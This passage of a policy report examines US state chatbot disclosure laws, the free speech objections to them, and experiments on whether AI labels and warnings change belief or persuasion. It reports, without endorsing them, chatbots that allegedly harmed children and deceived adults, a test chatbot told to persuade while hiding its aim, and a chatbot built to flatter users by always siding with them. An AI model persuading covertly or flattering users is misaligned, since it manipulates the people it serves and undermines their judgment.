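Other groups have drafted their own bills. New York's second law came from a state senator working with the attorney general's office and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduces bill*. The attorney general's involvement may explain why the law gives that office such wide powers. Consumer groups in several states back a model bill, EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), which treats chatbots as products.

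### Enforcement and federal resistance

The most prominent state cases so far concern harm and deception in general rather than missing notices. Early in 2026 Kentucky became the first state to sue Character.AI, which lets people create and talk to AI characters, alleging that it exposed children to sexual conduct and substance abuse. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* quotes a lawyer who expected many more cases like it. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October under their consumer protection laws, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults.

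By September, NPR had counted at least 75 lawsuits against AI developers over alleged harm from chatbots, many of them involving children. Character.AI settled several of the suits in January. These cases probably put more pressure on companies than the disclosure laws do, since a company can display every required notice and still face a claim that its product harmed a child.

The federal government has tried to limit state regulation. In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws, which Steve Padilla, the California state senator behind both SB 243 and Adam's Law, attacked as irresponsible. The US Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it from a budget bill. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not itself repeal any state law, and it told officials to exempt child safety laws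 from the federal override they were to propose to Congress. This exemption gives states another reason, besides the deaths described in the lawsuits, to write their chatbot rules as child protection.

The CHATBOT Act, a bipartisan Senate bill, would require companies to build family accounts that let parents control how children use chatbots. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) describes it as an early test of whether Congress can write rules that survive a free speech challenge, which many state laws on children's online safety have failed to do.

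### The free speech objection

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people say things as well as its power to silence them. A company could argue that a mandatory notice forces it to put the state's words in its product. It could also argue that a reminder every three hours interrupts a story for an adult who chose to take part and knows the other character is software.

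The usual reply comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case about lawyers' advertisements. The court allowed the government to require disclosure of factual and uncontroversial information about a service, as long as the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome. "You are talking to an AI" fits this test well because it is true and short, and it corrects a mistake that people plausibly make.

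The burden that a disclosure requirement imposes still matters. In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled against a California law that required unlicensed pregnancy centres to include a 29-word notice in their advertisements, in as many as 13 languages. A small label above a chat window is far less intrusive. A company would have a better case against frequent pop-ups, especially if the state could not show that users were confused.

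SB 243 also requires a warning that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. A company could argue that suitability is a matter of opinion, unlike the fact that its product is software. The words "may" and "some" make the warning harder to dispute but less informative.

New York's second law is more vulnerable to a legal challenge because it restricts what a chatbot can say. If a court treated a chatbot's answers as speech, the state would have to justify banning opinions and flattery, even when the users are children. The ban on encouraging self-harm would be much easier to defend.

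US courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In a case against Character.AI over the death of a 14-year-old, a federal judge declined at an early stage to treat the output as speech but left the question open, and the case settled in January 2026, before trial. The Tech Oversight Project's *AI Preemption Takes Center Stage, AI Chatbots Under Fire* overstates the ruling by saying that the judge rejected the idea that chatbots have free speech rights.

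Under both SB 243 and New York's second law, if a court strikes down one part, the rest remains in force. Companies in California could therefore get the suitability warning struck down and still have to tell people that a chatbot is not human.

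## What experiments show about AI disclosures and warnings

Laws that require chatbots to identify themselves as AI are based on the assumption that a notice changes what people believe or do. This only works if people notice it and understand that they are dealing with an AI. Ideally, they then trust the AI only as much as it deserves and come to less harm. An inspector can confirm that the notice is on the screen without checking whether any of this happens. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that people usually notice a prominent AI label, but that it does little to reduce a chatbot's influence on them.

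### Noticing and knowing

Small notices are easy to miss. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, some readers were shown a line naming an AI as the source of a text. Later, 58.5 percent of them said that the text had no source, and only about 35 percent correctly remembered an AI. Even in a laboratory on a research campus, 6 of the 40 participants in *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) missed or did not read a disclosure in at least one session.

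A chatbot can display an AI notice prominently, but many users don't need it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk briefly with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Some saw no notice. Others saw an "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout it, and 97.8 percent of them remembered the label. Yet 98 to 99 percent of people knew they had talked to an AI chatbot, whether or not they had seen a label.

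Written messages are harder to recognise as AI-generated. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy. Of those who saw no label, 31 percent thought an AI had written the message and 39 percent thought a person had. Of those told that an AI had written it, 94.6 percent believed that it had.

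An identity notice is therefore most useful where people would otherwise mistake an AI for a person, for example when an AI phones a restaurant. It adds little to a product that looks and behaves like a familiar chatbot, at least for adults who take online surveys. Children and people who rarely use computers may need it more.

### Persuasion and flattery

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also tested whether a notice makes people harder to persuade. Participants gave their view on one of 60 policies before and after chatting with a chatbot. A third of them saw the AI label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim.

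| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made no meaningful difference, and the results rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Reading the instructions cut the shift roughly in half. The experiment used one model and policies on which people had proved easy to persuade, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other conversations. It also required people to chat for at least two rounds, while at home some would have stopped chatting after reading the instructions.

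A campaign that instructs its chatbot to hide its aim is unlikely to publish those instructions, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures of purpose to be binding and auditable.

Gallegos and colleagues found much the same for written messages. These shifted readers' views by an average of 9.74 points, and an AI label changed that by only about 0.1 points compared with no label. Some studies in an earlier survey, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), did find a penalty for AI authorship. In one, people judged arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI instead of a human, especially a human expert. But that difference partly reflects the advantage of an expert's name. A labelling law would add an AI label where there was none, and Gallegos and colleagues found that this made almost no difference.

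Flattery is also hard to counter with a notice. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that always took their side. The banner "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on any measure. A warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong slightly reduced their trust in the chatbot's moral qualities, by 0.18 standard deviations. But it did not reliably make them less sure that they were in the right, or more willing to repair the relationship.

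The study cannot rule out that the warning had a small benefit, reducing people's certainty by up to 0.19 standard deviations. Still, changing a flattering chatbot seems better than warning people about it. New York's ban on chatbots flattering children takes that approach.

### Labels on media and on people's work

A warning that a video is fake has a stronger effect, probably because it gives people a reason to doubt the content itself. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments. In one, people watched a deepfake of a fictional official who seemed to admit taking a bribe. Without a warning, 86.5 percent judged him guilty because of the video, compared with 47.1 percent of those given a specific warning beforehand. When noise hid the confession in a real version of the video, the figure was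 10.4 percent.

Across the three experiments, about half of the people who believed the warning still relied on the video. The groups were small, and some participants may have treated the video as part of the researchers' story. But *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) also found, in two experiments with 1,250 people each, that a warning only partly worked.

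Lowering people's trust can be harmful when the content is real. When Clark and Lewandowsky falsely labelled a real confession as a deepfake, the share of participants who judged the official guilty because of it fell from 89.7 to 65.8 percent, so the same mistake could benefit a guilty politician.

Labels on images have a similar problem. In the two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, warning labels on posts with AI-generated images reduced belief in the implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, and reduced willingness to share the posts by somewhat less. But *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study in which labels also made people doubt true claims illustrated with AI images and more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made ones. People seem to have used the labels, which were about how an image was made, to judge whether the claim was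 true.

People who disclose that they used AI can also lose others' trust. *Being honest about using AI can backfire on your credibility* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports on 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students' trust fell by 16 percent when they learned that a professor used AI for grading, and clients' trust in graphic designers who disclosed using AI fell by 20 percent. *The transparency dilemma*, also by Schilke and Reimann, found that rewording the disclosure or making it mandatory did not prevent the loss. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that not every AI disclosure in news reduces trust.

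These experiments concern trust in people who use AI, not in chatbots, and they do not establish whether the lower trust was deserved, since a professor may grade better or worse with AI. But they do explain why voluntary disclosure is likely to fail. Someone who stays silent keeps the trust that an honest colleague loses, at least until somebody finds out. Schilke and Reimann's findings suggest that being exposed reduces trust even more than disclosing does, so a rule that people expect to be enforced would give them more reason to disclose.

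### Warnings about mistakes

Many AI products carry a general warning that they can make mistakes. Spearing and colleagues describe an earlier study in which such a warning did not by itself reduce the influence of a misleading AI-written text. The warning did make a later correction more effective, and the warning and correction together eliminated the text's influence. This approach still requires someone to find the error and correct it.

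Medical disclaimers have almost disappeared from language models' answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked 17 language models 500 medical questions, three times each. They counted an answer as having a disclaimer if it made clear that the AI was not a medical professional, but not if it only advised seeing a doctor. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3 percent for 2022 models to 0.97 percent for models from early 2025.

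The sample includes only one model from 2022, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the change could partly reflect the later addition of other companies' models. But the rate also fell among OpenAI's models, from 26.3 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5 percent for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-4.5.

The paper's figures for medical images are less convincing. It reports that the share with disclaimers fell to 1.05 percent in 2025, but one of the four models from that year, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, attached them to between 26 and 69 percent of images, depending on the type of image. A simple average across the four models would be about 10 percent.

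Sharma and colleagues want disclaimers in every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the question. But they only counted disclaimers and did not test whether patients acted more safely after reading one. The old disclaimers were also badly distributed. GPT-3.5 Turbo added them to 80.7 percent of answers about mental health but only 0.3 percent of answers about medication safety and drug interactions, where a mistake can be dangerous.

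### Could reminders harm lonely users?

The case against repeated reminders comes mainly from a February 2026 opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology. UW-Milwaukee summarises the paper in *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. People with companion chatbots generally know they are talking to software and become attached anyway. Many confide in a chatbot because, unlike a person, it will not judge them. Confiding strengthens attachment, so a reminder that the chatbot is not a person could encourage them to confide more and deepen the dependence that legislators want to prevent.

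A reminder could also distress someone who feels they have nobody else. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear that, in the most extreme cases, it could contribute to suicidal thoughts in people who want to join the chatbot in its own "reality".

Their evidence comes largely from users' own accounts. In WUWM's *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?* (2026), Laestadius says their earlier study of Replika, a companion chatbot openly advertised as an AI, found people forming friendships and romances with it while fully aware that it was an AI. Newer accounts fit parts of the argument. One participant in *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) felt safer sharing some things with an AI because people would be judgemental. Another user, in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), was sad to be "venting to an AI" because they had no one else.

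These accounts make it plausible that reminders cause distress, but they don't establish that they do, or how often. The fear about suicide is based partly on the final message of one young person who died. A randomised trial would be stronger evidence, but Laestadius points out that it would be hard to get ethical approval to experiment on people in crisis, and that the chatbot companies hold the relevant data.

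There is also some tension in the argument, because if users already know that a chatbot is not human, a reminder should have little effect, good or bad. The best answer is probably that people can know a fact without thinking about it, and that a painful conversation is a bad time to remind them. But if so, reminders might also interrupt an unhealthy attachment, as their supporters hope.

Supporters of reminders include an expert panel of the American Psychological Association, which encourages developers to build them in. Supporters can also cite Laestadius's own observation that people may know a chatbot is not human and still feel that it is "a bit sentient". New York's reminder addresses that feeling because it must tell users that the companion cannot feel human emotion, according to *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026).

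A broader defence is that legislatures can't wait for perfect evidence. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study for Virginia's legislature, argues that waiting for science and relying on companies' promises both failed with social media. It recommends acting now and reviewing the laws' effects later. This is a good argument for regulating chatbots, but a weaker one for requiring reminders.

Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment offers some indirect evidence, since the plain AI banner did not make people less willing to return to the chatbot. But each participant had only one short conversation, and the researchers did not select people who were lonely or already attached to a chatbot.

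Laestadius agrees that a chatbot should never lie about its status, so the disagreement is mostly about timing and repetition. A three-hour timer goes off regardless of what the user is talking about. Legislators could let a company postpone the reminder while it refers someone in distress to help. They could also require companies to test different wordings and intervals on randomly chosen users, with independent safety monitoring, and publish the results. Every user would still receive a lawful reminder, which should make the ethical problem easier to manage.

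### Why repeated notices fade

A reminder that works the first time may not work the fiftieth, because people respond less to something that keeps recurring. Psychologists call this habituation. Eye-tracking and brain-imaging research on computer security warnings has found that attention drops as early as the second viewing and recovers only partly after a break. This happens without people deciding to ignore the warning. False alarms make people even less likely to heed warnings, because they learn that nothing bad happens when they click past.

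Changing a warning's appearance slows the decline. So does making people engage with the important part before they can continue, for instance by selecting the name of the program they are about to install. Showing fewer unnecessary warnings helps too.

A companion chatbot that displays the same sentence every three hours does none of this. Someone who uses it for six hours a day could see the sentence more than 700 times a year. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that even the disclosure of the chatbot's instructions might lose some of its effect with repetition, and their participants saw it only once.

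The remedies have drawbacks. Inspectors would have to check several versions of a changing notice, and a notice that requires a click could become another obstacle to dismiss, like a cookie banner. A sensible compromise would combine a permanent label that people can check when unsure with occasional reminders that vary in form and appear when the information matters, such as before the chatbot answers a question about a medicine.

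### What a performance-based rule would measure

A performance-based disclosure rule would specify what users must know and leave the design of the notice to the company. For example, it might require at least 90 percent of a representative sample of users to state the key fact in their own words after an ordinary session. With 400 users, the measured share would usually be within five percentage points of the true share. Children and older people would need separate samples, because a good average could hide a poor result for either group.

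In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 29.5 percent of the people who saw no label later remembered seeing one, so memory of a notice is a poor measure of whether it worked. A tester should therefore ask people "What were you talking to?" before asking about any notice. Testing a second group without the notice would show how much difference it made.

| Outcome | What to measure after a session | Useful comparison |
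|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The share who can repeat what the notice told them | People who saw no notice |
| Knowing | The share who can state the key fact | The same product without the notice |
| Appropriate trust | How many wrong answers users accept and how many right ones they reject | The same answers without the notice |
| Protection from harm | Changes in opinions, spending or wellbeing, including some weeks later | Users who saw a different notice or none |

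The choice of key fact matters more than the exact pass mark. If the key fact is only "I was talking to an AI", many chatbots would pass without any notice. A regulator could accept that result as evidence that the AI is obvious, which would give companies a clearer version of the European exception. For a campaign's chatbot, the key fact should be who runs it and what it is meant to achieve. For a health chatbot, it might be which kinds of question it often gets wrong.

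Testing whether users know they are talking to an AI is fairly cheap, and a regulator could require it for every large product. Tests of trust and harm cost more and take longer, so it would make sense to reserve them for products that give medical advice, try to persuade people or encourage emotional attachment. A knowledge test alone would not be enough for those products, because a chatbot can still sway people who know it is an AI.
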